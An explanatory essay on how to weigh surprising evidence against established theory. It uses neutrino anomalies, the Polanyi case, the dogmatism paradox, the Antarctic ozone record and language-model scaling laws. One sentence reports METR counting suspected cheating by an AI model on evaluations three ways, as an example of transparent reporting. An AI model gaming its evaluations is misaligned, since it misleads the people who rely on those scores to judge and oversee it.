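In the case of the Moon, this gives Newton's theory a probability of 0.36/0.46, or 78%, and the auxiliary assumption a probability of 13%. Dorling's calculation gives the same numbers when every rival explains the motion. On Strevens's account, the more probable assumption always loses less probability, which is the rule Dorling rejected.

Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected to the approximations Strevens used, and the two sides exchanged replies until 2007. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis*, a comparison of the two models, also prefers Dorling's. That seems right for the Moon, because astronomers knew the direction and size of the prediction's error, and knew that the rival theories couldn't explain it either. Strevens's formula leaves that information out of the first part of its calculation. It suits someone who has heard only that a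 result contradicts a theory, and doesn't know how the alternatives fare.

### Mayo's objection

Mayo thinks neither kind of calculation solves Duhem's problem. She calls Dorling's exercise a homework problem in which someone who knows which assumption the scientists blamed has to find probabilities that yield that answer. If the theory and the auxiliary swap places throughout the calculation, the same arithmetic leads to blaming the theory. Dorling's own swap doesn't have this effect because he exchanged only the priors and left the rivals' explanatory weakness unchanged. Hartmann (2024), who defends Bayesian methods, also doubts that Dorling's solution would have impressed Lakatos.

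Mayo holds that an anomaly counts against a theory only once people have ruled out an error in the auxiliary with a severe test, one that would very probably have exposed the error if it existed. She distinguishes positive evidence that the auxiliary is false from merely being unable to rule that out. Dorling's 0.3% amounts to near certainty that some other influence was at work, but Mayo thinks the Moon's motion alone warranted only the weaker conclusion that such an influence could not be ruled out.

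She is right that no calculation can replace looking for the error. If tidal friction slows the Earth, the Sun and planets should also seem to speed up, each in proportion to its motion across the sky. Harold Spencer Jones published evidence of this in 1939 that didn't depend on anyone's opinion of Newton. But astronomers had to choose where to look first, and a rough comparison like Dorling's is useful for that. It directed them to the auxiliary assumption, and a separate observation then confirmed the choice.

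### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

The OPERA experiment in Italy timed neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost unhindered, on their way from CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN Courier's *OPERA reports time-of-flight anomaly* (2011) gives the distance as 730 km and the number of neutrinos detected as more than 15,000. OPERA measured them arriving about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner than light would have. Light takes about 2.4 milliseconds to make the trip. Astronomy's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* (2011) puts the discrepancy at only 20 parts per million, but it was about six times the experiment's estimated uncertainty.

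Physicists had good reason, independent of OPERA, to doubt that neutrinos had travelled faster than light. In 1987 detectors had picked up neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light years away, a few hours before its light arrived. If those neutrinos had exceeded the speed of light by as much as OPERA reported, they would have arrived more than three years early. They had less than a thousandth of the energy of OPERA's, so someone defending the result could still have supposed that only high-energy neutrinos travel faster than light. But Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow calculated that such neutrinos would lose much of their energy on the way, and ICARUS, a detector in the same laboratory as OPERA, found no such loss.

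Suppose a physicist put the chance that neutrinos can travel faster than light at one in a million, and the chance of a timing fault of about the right size and direction at one in 2,000. The odds would favour a fault by about 500 to 1, even before anyone had found it. The OPERA team seems to have reasoned similarly, since it announced an anomaly and asked other physicists to look for the mistake.

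The team might have misjudged when the neutrinos set out, because CERN had sent them in pulses lasting about 10,000 nanoseconds. *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* (2011), in an update of 18 November, describes a repeat with pulses of only three nanoseconds. About 20 neutrinos were enough to time the trip precisely, and they still arrived early. The repeat ruled out that mistake but not a fault in the clocks or cables, because it used the same ones.

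In February 2012 the team reported two possible faults. One, in an oscillator, could have made the trip seem too long, so correcting it would have made the neutrinos seem even faster (Physics Today, *CERN issues statement about OPERA neutrino result*, 2012). The other was in an optical fibre connector (New Electronics, *OPERA reports anomaly in time flight of neutrinos*). The team found that the loose connection had made the trip seem about 73 nanoseconds too short, while the oscillator had made it seem about 15 nanoseconds too long. Together, the two faults made the trip seem about 58 nanoseconds too short, which is almost exactly the effect the team had to explain.

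ICARUS then timed seven neutrinos with a partly different system and found that they travelled at the speed of light, according to a page from the Swiss institute EPFL. By June 2012 four experiments agreed on that speed, and CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* attributes the original result to the faulty fibre system. The seven neutrinos were better evidence than the original 15,000 because the system that timed the 15,000 was faulty.

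### The missing solar neutrinos

The physicist Raymond Davis had a result as unwelcome as OPERA's that turned out to be correct, so the OPERA case doesn't justify always betting on the theory. In a gold mine in South Dakota, Davis filled a tank with about 600 tonnes of cleaning fluid, in which neutrinos from the Sun occasionally turn a chlorine atom into argon. His first results, in 1968, were well below what John Bahcall's model of the Sun predicted. Over the next 25 years, Davis found about one new argon atom every two days, a third of the expected number.

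The shortfall had three possible explanations: Davis might have been losing argon atoms, Bahcall's model might have been wrong, or something might have happened to the neutrinos on the way. Particle theory at the time treated neutrinos as massless, which implied that the electron neutrinos the Sun makes would stay electron neutrinos. Davis's tank could detect only that type.

Many physicists suspected that either Davis's experiment or the solar model was wrong. The experiment was open to doubt because it required counting a few dozen atoms in 600 tonnes of liquid, but Davis added known amounts of argon to the tank and recovered nearly all of it. It was also reasonable to doubt the solar model, because the neutrinos he could best detect come from a reaction so sensitive to temperature that a solar core about 4% cooler would have cut their number to a third.

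Over the following decades this explanation became harder to defend. From 1989 the Kamiokande detector in Japan, which recorded neutrinos as flashes of light in water, found about half the expected number. Gallium detectors, which could register the much more common low-energy neutrinos, also found a shortage. The Sun's brightness largely determines how many of those it produces, so a slightly cooler core couldn't explain the shortage. By the late 1990s measurements of sound waves inside the Sun matched Bahcall's model to within a fraction of one percent.

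The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada settled the question in 2001 and 2002. Its heavy-water detector could measure electron neutrinos separately and all three types together. It found 1.76 million electron neutrinos per square centimetre per second and 5.09 million of all types, close to the 5.05 million the model had predicted. About two thirds of the neutrinos had changed type on the way, which requires them to have mass.

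Davis, Bahcall and nearly all of nuclear physics had been right. The mistaken assumption was a small part of particle theory, and Vladimir Gribov and Bruno Pontecorvo had suggested in 1969 that it might be false. Few physicists took their suggestion seriously for about the first ten years. That mistake was like leaving the last theory out of Fitelson and Thomason's urn.

### Polanyi's defence of his own rejection

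Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian chemist who later became a philosopher, published a theory in 1914 of how gases stick to solids, which chemists call adsorption. He supposed that a solid attracts gas molecules from some distance, so that they pile up in a layer many molecules thick. At a given point, the strength of the attraction is the work needed to compress the gas there until it condenses:

ε = RT ln(pₛ/p),

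where *p* is the pressure of the gas, *pₛ* the pressure at which it would condense anyway, *T* the absolute temperature and *R* a constant. If the attraction doesn't depend on temperature, the volume of gas a solid holds depends only on ε. A chemist can therefore measure a solid at one temperature and predict what it will do at another. A piece of charcoal at 300 kelvin and 10% of the condensing pressure should hold the same volume as at 350 kelvin and 14%. Measurements fitted this well.

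Irving Langmuir soon published a different theory, in which the gas forms a layer one molecule thick and the forces reach no further than a chemical bond. He had good experiments on flat surfaces and the support of the new atomic physics, which explained the forces between atoms as electrical. Nobody could see how an electrically neutral molecule would be attracted to a surface several molecules away. When Polanyi presented his theory in Berlin in 1921, Fritz Haber and Albert Einstein rejected it for ignoring what physicists knew about matter.

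In 1930 Fritz London used quantum mechanics to show that neutral molecules do attract each other, and that molecules between them don't block the attraction. He and Polanyi published the consequences for adsorption that year, but most chemists took little notice for many years. Chemists now use descendants of Polanyi's theory for porous materials such as activated carbon, while Langmuir's theory remains the standard description of a single adsorbed layer.

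In *Science* in 1963, Polanyi argued that this failure couldn't have been avoided. He reasoned that scientists need a shared view of how the world works to judge one another's claims. Most claims that contradict that view are wrong, and no one has time to find out why in each case. So there has to be a strong presumption against them, even when scientists can't explain the contrary evidence, or journals would fill with nonsense. Polanyi thought science needed this presumption even though it had led scientists to reject his own theory. He also thought some dissent was necessary, but that it had to be limited and the dissenter had to bear the risk.

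Polanyi's argument is better than it first appears, because it is about the rule for accepting theories, not his individual case. Anyone who says Haber should have believed him in 1921 needs a rule that would have accepted his theory without also accepting many bad ones.

But Haber and Einstein could have accepted that Polanyi's formula fitted the measurements while doubting the forces he used to explain it. Other chemists could then have tried the formula on more gases and solids with little effort and without accepting his physics. A shortage of time and journal space is a good reason to limit how many claims people pursue, but it isn't evidence that a particular claim is false.

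Polanyi's argument also fits the years before 1930 much better than those after. Once London had shown that the forces exist, the accepted view of matter no longer ruled the theory out, and chemists who still ignored it did so out of habit. Polanyi may also have underestimated the harm his rule can do. He had other successful work to sustain his career, whereas a chemist whose correct theory ended his career in 1921 probably wouldn't have been in a position to write about it in 1963.

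### What people could tell at the time

A theory's general reputation is a poor guide unless some of the evidence for it concerns the part that the report contradicts. Physicists had some evidence at the time for trusting relativity in 2011 and doubting the massless neutrino in 1968. Relativity and particle theory both had a great deal of support, but relativity's support covered the point in dispute, since observers had already timed neutrinos over 168,000 light years. Nobody had checked whether neutrinos keep their type over the 150 million kilometres from the Sun. Similarly, the electrical theory of matter that Haber and Einstein relied on had been very successful inside atoms but had not yet explained the attraction between neutral molecules that makes gases condense.

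Repeating the measurements by a different method also distinguished the cases, though only after some time. OPERA's result held up when the measurement was repeated with the same clocks, but not with different ones. The solar neutrino deficit persisted when detectors used water and then gallium instead of chlorine, and each change left fewer errors that could explain it. In 1968 a physicist could reasonably have thought that an error in the experiment or the solar model was the best explanation, but not by the late 1990s. Polanyi's critics had no such result to consider in 1921. Many measurements fitted his theory, but they were of the same sort, and chemists could often fit Langmuir's formula to them as well.

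It also helps to ask whether the doubters can name a possible error and say how to find it. OPERA's doubters had a limited list of clocks, cables and distances to check, and after five months one of them turned out to be wrong. Davis's critics suggested that he was losing argon, but his tests kept failing to find any loss. Each negative result should have shifted some of their suspicion elsewhere. Polanyi's critics objected that no known force could do what he needed, which gave nobody a measurement to repeat. That kind of objection depends on the list of known forces being complete.

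Someone who doubts the company's 70% score has no evidence nearly as strong as the 1987 neutrinos, but most of the possible errors she can name would take days to check, not decades. If the score survives those checks, she should quickly accept it over the trend.

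## Whether contrary evidence may be dismissed in advance

A reader who is sure enough of a background theory may think that checking a contrary report is a waste of time, because if the theory is true, the report must be wrong. The philosopher Saul Kripke turned this reasoning into a paradox in a 1972 lecture in Cambridge, and Gilbert Harman published it the following year.

### The dogmatism paradox

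Anna parked her car on Elm Street an hour ago and knows that it is still there. She could apparently reason as follows:

1. I know that my car is on Elm Street.
2. If it is there, any evidence that it isn't is misleading.
3. So I know that any such evidence is misleading.
4. I should ignore evidence that I know is misleading.
5. So I should ignore any evidence, now or later, that my car isn't on Elm Street.

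Each step looks harmless, but the conclusion is absurd. If a friend rings to say that the parking space is empty, Anna should listen.

Harman replied that new evidence can make a person lose knowledge. Before the call, Anna knows that any report that her car is gone would be misleading. After it, she may no longer know that her car is there, in which case she doesn't know that her friend is wrong either. Kelly (2008) explains in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* that, on this reply, Anna never both has the evidence and is justified in dismissing it. Roy Sorensen developed the point in 1988, arguing that Anna has what he called "junk knowledge". She can know that *if* her friend says the car is gone, he is mistaken, but she can't use this to conclude that he is mistaken, because hearing him say so takes away her reason to believe the conditional.

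Harman's reply works less well when the contrary evidence is weak. Suppose Anna's odds are 999 to 1 that the car is there, and she hears a vague remark that is twice as probable if someone has stolen it as if no one has. Her odds fall to about 500 to 1, and many people would say she still knows where her car is. If she does, then by step 4 she may ignore the remark. But ten independent remarks of this kind, taken together, would lower her odds to about even. If she ignored each one as it arrived, her odds would stay at 999 to 1.

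Kripke was also thinking of a resolution made in advance. Anna could decide not to answer the phone, and Harman's reply applies only once she has picked it up. In *Fallibility and dogmatism*, Salow (2024) writes that the best existing replies to this version base decisions on the underlying probabilities rather than on what a person knows. Anna may know where her car is and still have a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, which is reason enough to take a short call. In *The Dogmatism Puzzle Undone*, Simpson (2024) attacks the argument earlier, at step 3, by denying that knowing something puts a person in a position to know that all evidence against it is misleading.

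Someone who dismisses all contrary evidence in advance in effect gives the contrary claim a prior probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. The statistician Dennis Lindley recommended reserving zero for logical impossibilities. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's 1650 plea to the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. People seldom state a prior of zero, but someone who can't describe any result that would change her mind is probably using one.

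### Unequal scrutiny

People rarely refuse to look at contrary evidence, but much more often they scrutinize it more closely than evidence that supports their view. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper ran the best-known experiment on this in 1979, and *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) describes its design. From 151 Stanford undergraduates, the researchers chose 24 who firmly supported the death penalty and 24 who firmly opposed it. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states, and the researchers varied which method went with which finding.

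The students rated how well the researchers had carried out each study, on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty gave the study that found deterrence 1.5 and the other −1.6. Opponents rated the same two studies −2.1 and −0.3, respectively. After reading both, supporters said they had moved a further 1.5 points in favour of the death penalty, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points against it.

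That last result made the experiment famous, but it is the weaker of the two. The students reported their own change of mind, and they all saw the same mixed evidence, so there was no comparison group. Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure in 2014 with 118 people and got the same pattern. But when they randomly gave people different amounts of evidence on each side, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence. Kuhn and Lao's *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) had already found that mixed evidence pushes some people to extremes, but infrequently. So people rate unwelcome studies lower, but usually still shift their views toward what those studies found.

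Scientists also mark down evidence that contradicts their beliefs. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, found that advanced science students rated research reports more highly when they agreed with the conclusions, and that the effect grew with the strength of their beliefs. He then wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics. According to *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs*, a blog post on the study, he sent them a made-up report of a telepathy experiment, which was either well or badly designed and had either a positive or a negative result.

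Both the parapsychologists and the sceptics preferred reports that agreed with their views. According to *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), this preference was somewhat stronger among the sceptics, though the difference was only marginally significant. Only 38% of the parapsychologists (roughly 74 people) and 30% of the sceptics (roughly 39) replied, so the comparison between the groups deserves little weight.

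Kelly argues that extra scrutiny can still be reasonable. He imagines Cebes, a character in Plato, hearing Socrates argue that the soul is immortal. Cebes might reject the argument simply because he disbelieves its conclusion, as Kripke's dogmatist does. Or his disbelief might make him search harder for a flaw and find that Socrates has used a word in two senses. He would then have a good reason to reject the argument, since the flaw would be just as real if a believer in immortality had found it. Motl's search for the mistake in Atiyah's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was of this second kind.

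Kelly adds that scientists routinely work this way. They look much harder for new explanations of results that don't fit their theory than of results that do, and it would be odd to call that irrational.

But if everyone in a field does this, the evidence becomes lopsided. Suppose ten reports support a theory, ten contradict it, and three on each side have a serious flaw. If all the researchers accept the theory, they may examine the contrary reports closely and reject the three flawed ones, but miss the three flawed ones on their own side. The count is then 10 to 7 in favour of the theory, although the evidence was evenly balanced and every rejection was correct. In a field with two camps, each camp would count 10 to 7 in favour of its own view.

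Kelly concludes that people who know about this tendency should be less confident of beliefs they have held for a long time. A field with enough resources can apply a more precise remedy by examining a sample of the welcome reports just as closely and seeing how many fail. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified is an example of uneven scrutiny, because it concentrated on problems that models often failed. An audit like that is good at finding tests that reject correct repairs, but much worse at finding tests that accept wrong ones.

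### When a surprising result lowers trust in its source

Lord, Ross and Lepper partly defended their students, writing that it is reasonable to give more credence to studies that agree with something already well established. Kelly objects that this makes belief depend on the order in which evidence arrives. Someone who hears first from an expert who says yes would discount an equally good expert who says no, and would have believed the opposite if they had heard from the second expert first.

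A simple model, based on one in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, shows what is right in each position. In it, a source is either reliable or gives answers unrelated to the truth. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that an AI model has some capability and an 80% chance that the laboratory testing it is reliable. A reliable laboratory reports the capability exactly when it is real. An unreliable one reports it half the time, whether or not it is real. The laboratory reports the capability, which can happen in three ways.

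| Laboratory | Capability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Real | 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.040 |
| Unreliable | Real | 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.005 |
| Unreliable | Not real | 0.20 × 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.095 |

The total is 0.140. The first row makes up 29% of it, so the reader's trust in the laboratory should fall from 80% to 29%. The first two rows make up 32%, so her confidence in the capability should rise from 5% to 32%. She can consistently trust a source less because of what it reported and still believe the report more than she did before.

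The reader has lowered the laboratory's rating to 29%, and she now makes the mistake of using that figure to work out how much the report should move her from her prior of 5%. Running the same calculation with 29% in place of 80% gives about 9%. But she lowered the rating only because she thought the capability improbable, so she has counted that improbability twice. If she counted it a third time, she would be at 5.4%, almost as if she had never read the report.

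She can use the lower rating for the laboratory's next report, on another subject, as long as she remembers that the rating depends on her doubts about this one. If an outside team confirms the capability, her trust in the laboratory should rise to 89%, above where it started.

Suppose a second laboratory, initially just as trustworthy, independently reports that the model lacks the capability. The two reports cancel out in either order, leaving the reader's probability that the model has the capability at 5%. Her trust is then 84% in the laboratory that agreed with her and 4% in the other. So Lord, Ross and Lepper were right that she may rate the agreeing study more highly, and Kelly is right that she may not then give the other study less weight in deciding whether the model has the capability.

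One way to avoid counting the prior twice is to judge a study's methods before seeing its results. Some journals do this by deciding whether to publish a study before anyone has collected the data. Growing disagreement between two people doesn't prove that either has counted the prior twice. According to *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, two ideally rational people can move further apart even when they share an endless supply of evidence.

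### The Antarctic ozone record

Expectations can also be built into data-processing software. The usual example is the Antarctic ozone hole, which Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey announced in May 1985. In the familiar story, a NASA satellite had already seen it, but NASA's software threw out the low readings as errors, and NASA recovered them only after Farman's paper appeared. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt had often told a version of this story, but when he looked for a reference, he found that it was mostly true, "but not quite" (*What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, 2017).

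The software flagged any reading below 180 Dobson units (equivalent to a layer of pure ozone 1.8 mm thick at ground-level pressure) as suspect, but it did not delete those readings. In *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, a letter to a statistics bulletin, Pukelsheim (1990) prints a reply from Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's ozone processing team, who wrote that "data are never just thrown out". McPeters traced the myth that the data were deleted to a colleague's mistaken answer in a television interview.

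The threshold reflected a limit of the software as well as an expectation about how much ozone there should be. Bhartia and McPeters (2018) explain in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that the software calculated the amount of ozone by comparing the satellite's measurements with 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere. These profiles covered totals from 200 to 650 units, and the software could not give a reliable answer far outside that range.

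In mid-1984 (accounts differ on whether it was June, July or August), NASA's team processed the data for October 1983 and noticed a sudden rise in flags. The team ruled out a failing instrument and then looked for a measurement from the ground. The South Pole station, which had a good record, reported about 300 units where the satellite showed less than 180. The station was wrong because its observers had taken their readings at the wrong wavelengths. Its data for October 1984 agreed with the satellite, and that December the team submitted a summary of its findings to a conference, five months before Farman's paper came out.

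Farman remembered it differently. In an interview that a reader quotes beneath Schmidt's article, he said that NASA had been flagging something like 70% of the October data "but no-one was looking at it". Bhartia and McPeters are defending their own team, so their account alone wouldn't settle the matter, but the conference summary of December 1984 is hard to explain if nobody had looked at the data.

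NASA's closer scrutiny of the surprising readings was reasonable, but it still misled the team for several months. The South Pole figure looked normal, so the team judged the satellite against it. The error in the South Pole figure didn't appear in print until 1986. Poor communication also caused delay. In October 1983 Jonathan Shanklin, one of Farman's co-authors, wrote to NASA to ask whether satellites could confirm his low readings, but his letter went to a centre that did not run the satellite's ozone instruments.

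The case supports the rule that an evaluator may flag results that conflict with background theory, provided that she keeps them, counts them and looks into any change in the count. This is nearly the opposite of the lesson usually drawn from the case. The flags were concentrated over Antarctica in spring, while readings elsewhere were normal. Random faults would have scattered flags around the globe. Deleting the flagged readings would have hidden this pattern. Because NASA still had the data, the team could also reprocess them after adding profiles with less ozone.

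METR followed the rule when it published GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon three ways, with suspected cheating counted as failure, excluded, and counted as success. If it had quietly dropped the suspicious runs, readers would have had only one of those numbers and no way to question it. A reader can do something similar by keeping a list of the reports she has discounted and her reasons. If many of those reports later turn out to be true, her priors were too low.

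### Priors chosen to fit the verdict

Someone who dislikes a result can always claim to have thought it extremely improbable. *In Defense of Prior Probability*, by the neurologist Steven Novella (2015), quotes a correspondent's worry that a sceptic could set her prior after the fact, just low enough to discard the evidence.

Novella answers that science needs such judgements, that they are clear in extreme cases, and that individual biases tend to average out when many people judge. He is right about extreme cases. But biases average out only if they are independent, and members of the same field have often read the same textbooks and trust the same trend lines.

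Stating priors in advance is a better safeguard. Before a new model comes out, a forecaster can write down the probability that it will score above 60% on a named test with a named harness, and what she would accept as proof. If the model then scores 70%, she can't claim that she had always thought such a score a one-in-a-million event. It also helps to write down how she would treat a surprisingly low score. If she would accept a low score from a single run but demand three audits of a high score, she should be able to say why.

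Many claims arrive before anyone has stated a prior. For these there is reverse-Bayes analysis, which the statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1950 and which Robert Matthews and Leonhard Held have since developed. The usual calculation starts with a prior and ends with a verdict. The reverse one starts with the verdict and works out what prior it requires:

required prior odds = posterior odds / likelihood ratio.

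Suppose a critic says that a reported capability is still less than 5% likely after seeing the report, or odds below 1 to 19. If the capability would certainly have led to the report, the prior she needs depends only on how likely the same report would be if the capability weren't real.

| Chance of the report if the claim is false | Prior needed to keep the claim below 5% |
|---|---|
| 5% | less than about 1 in 380 |
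| 2.5% | less than about 1 in 760 |
| 0.1% | less than about 1 in 19,000 |

Other people can now judge whether the critic's prior is believable, even if they can't tell what she thought beforehand. A critic relying on a three-point trend line would have trouble defending a prior of 1 in 380, let alone 1 in 19,000. If she dismisses the claim as firmly after a careful audit as she did before it, the table shows how much her prior must have changed.

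The calculation can also show that a rejection was sound. Novella mentions Orbo, a small cube that supposedly recharges electronic gadgets with free energy and that its makers would not let anyone open. Even if only one such demonstration in a hundred were a trick or a mistake, the prior would have to be below about 1 in 1,900 to keep the claim's probability under 5%, and the laws of thermodynamics justify a far lower prior.

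A critic could instead keep her prior and exaggerate the chance of error, but the same method can test that. With a prior of 5%, she can think the claim more likely false than true only if the report had more than a 1 in 19 chance of appearing even if the claim were false. If an audit has already reduced that chance to 0.1%, she has to explain what the auditors missed.

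## Whether smooth scaling rules out a sudden ability

Language models' average error falls steadily with scale, but this mostly doesn't make a sudden new ability improbable. People who give such an ability a low prior can often cite the scaling laws that describe this trend, which are better evidence than a line through three test scores. Their argument for discounting begins with two steps: the theory is well supported, and it makes the ability improbable. The first step holds up fairly well for average error, but the second assumes that abilities improve just as smoothly.

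### The formula and a forecast from it

Scaling laws describe a language model's average error, called the loss, over a large body of text. The model gives a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability of *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. The loss is 0 when *p* is 1, about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5 and about 2.3 when *p* is 0.1.

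Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the average falls as a power of the model's size, the amount of training data and the computing power used, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with a floor:

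L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can be certain what a writer will put next. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited training.

The two teams disagreed about how to use more computing power. Given ten times as much, Kaplan's team would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used 1.8 times as much data, while Hoffmann's team would have increased both by about 3.2 times. To test this, Hoffmann's team trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They used the same amount of computing power as had been used for an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide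 range of tests.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later found that Hoffmann's fitting program had stopped too early and that the published paper had rounded the results too coarsely. Their corrected version is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

For a model of Chinchilla's size and training, the formula gives a loss of 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739. A model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much data, needs about a hundred times the computing power, and its predicted loss is 1.8172 + 0.0366 + 0.0324 = 1.8862.

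The hundredfold increase therefore lowers the loss by 0.088, or about 4%, which is equivalent to raising the probability the model assigns to every correct token from 13.9% to 15.2%. With Hoffmann's original numbers, the larger model's predicted loss is 1.806. The two forecasts differ by 0.080, nearly as much as the improvement predicted with the corrected numbers, even though both teams fitted the same formula to overlapping sets of runs.

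### How well the fits hold

A research project called Delphi provides a stricter test, because its 88 training runs all followed one recipe. *Meta Models* (2026) reports forecasts of the loss in seven of those runs, based on the other 81. The largest of the seven used 333 times as much computing power as any of the 81. The Delphi team's own forecast missed by 0.018 on average, and a newer method in *Meta Models* missed by 0.009. The Chinchilla formula, fitted to the same 81 runs, missed by 0.149. Loss can therefore be predictable over a long range, but a forecaster who relies on the best-known formula may miss by eight times as much as one who uses another method.

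Many curves fit the same points almost equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of runs and looked for curves that fitted each set at least as well as the one the standard procedure had found. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest computing budget. Depending on the set, the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the computing power needed to reach a given loss. Some of this spread arose because the standard procedure had not found the best fit. But in an artificial example, two curves within 1% of the best fit still differed by a factor of 75. These factors make the disagreement sound larger than it is, since a hundredfold increase in computing power changed the loss by only 0.088 in the Chinchilla example.

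The pattern also appears only in well-tuned models. Before each run, developers choose settings such as how far to adjust the parameters at each step. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained small models and found no scaling law when they tried four combinations of settings at each size. They needed 256 combinations to get an accurate law. Larger models were less sensitive to these choices.

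Researchers are still improving the formula. *Predictable Scale* (2025) proposes one that predicts the loss of a 25-billion-parameter model much more accurately than Chinchilla's does. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms Hoffmann's practical advice on how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data, which has held up better than the exact numbers.

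### A skill too rare to show in the average

Suppose one token in 10,000, or 0.01%, is a digit in the answer to a sum. A model that can't add gives each correct digit a probability of one in ten, for a loss of 2.30. Its successor has learned to add and gives each correct digit 99%, for a loss of 0.01. The effect on the average is

0.0001 × (2.30 − 0.01) ≈ 0.00023.

As the model's score on sums with three-digit answers rises from 0.1% to 97%, its average loss falls from 1.9739 to about 1.9737. The Delphi team's typical forecasting error was about 80 times larger than that drop, so nobody could use the loss curve to detect the new skill or rule it out.

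A scaling law does limit the total improvement. A hundredfold increase yields 0.088, which is enough for about 380 skills of this size. If a developer reported that a model trained in the usual way had suddenly become far better at predicting all kinds of text, the law would be a good reason for doubt. But we can't tell from the law which skills make up the 380, or whether they appear one at a time or many at once. It doesn't justify dismissing a report about one rare skill, because it describes the average across all text and not each skill.

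### Smooth averages made of abrupt gains

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose a theory in which abrupt gains average out to a smooth curve. They suppose that models learn indivisible pieces, called quanta, such as a fact or a rule for continuing a list of numbers. A model either has a given quantum or doesn't. They also suppose that models learn the most frequently useful quanta first, and that how often each quantum is useful follows a power law.

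For a simple case, let the *k*th quantum matter on a share of the text proportional to 1/*k*². A model that has learned the first *n* quanta still loses accuracy wherever it needs one of the others, so its loss above the floor is proportional to

1/(n+1)² + 1/(n+2)² + 1/(n+3)² + … ≈ 1/n.

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a model ten times larger holds ten times as many quanta and has a tenth of the loss above the floor, so this loss follows a power law in model size. Learning the 1,000th quantum removes only about 0.1% of the remaining loss, even though the model goes from failure to success wherever that quantum matters.

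Michaud and his colleagues built an artificial problem to show that average loss can fall smoothly even when a network learns individual tasks suddenly. It consisted of 500 tasks, some far more common than others. In each, a small neural network had to determine whether the number of ones in three specific positions of a 100-digit binary string was odd or even. As the network or the amount of data grew, the average loss fell roughly as a power law, but on each task the network failed below a certain size or amount of data and succeeded above it.

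The pattern was less clear in real language models. In the Pythia family, the loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that tokens in this second group depend on several quanta. This explanation is hard to test, because enough small steps can approximate any smooth curve. They concede that learning may not be discrete, and that some of the sharp drops may be noise, since they had only one training run at each size.

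In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) grouped examples on which a model improved at the same time during training. They found frequent breakthroughs on these groups, in both arithmetic and English text, that did not show in the overall loss. However, a sudden improvement in performance doesn't necessarily mean that the model learned suddenly. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes models that gradually built up useful internal features while still failing a task, and then suddenly mastered it.

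*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the quantization model for treating skills as independent when some depend on others. It also objects that researchers can identify quanta only after training, and that these quanta often don't match any skill a person would recognise. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) adds that a jump on a task doesn't show whether the model acquired one reusable piece or several partial ones. These are serious problems for forecasting. Michaud's team had suggested predicting a future ability by estimating how often the skill would help with the training text, but researchers can't make that estimate for a skill they can identify only after training.

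Step 2 holds only if smooth loss is evidence against abrupt abilities, and rejecting the quantization model does not show that it is. If the loss curve would look about equally smooth whether abilities arrived abruptly or gradually, its smoothness is not evidence either way.

### Predicting scores on particular tasks

Forecasters can also try to extrapolate performance on the task itself. In 2023 this seemed promising, because OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance from experiments that used 0.1% of its computing power, according to Lockwood. But Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* warns that a precise forecast of a model's loss may not reveal which new tasks it will solve. Before anyone has solved a complex task, people may not know how to divide it into simpler parts on which they could predict progress.

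In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on 18 of them, or 39%. On the others it got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, varied noisily or showed no trend. The pattern also depended on the set-up. Scores on a test of common-sense questions followed a regular trend in one project and an irregular one in another that differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

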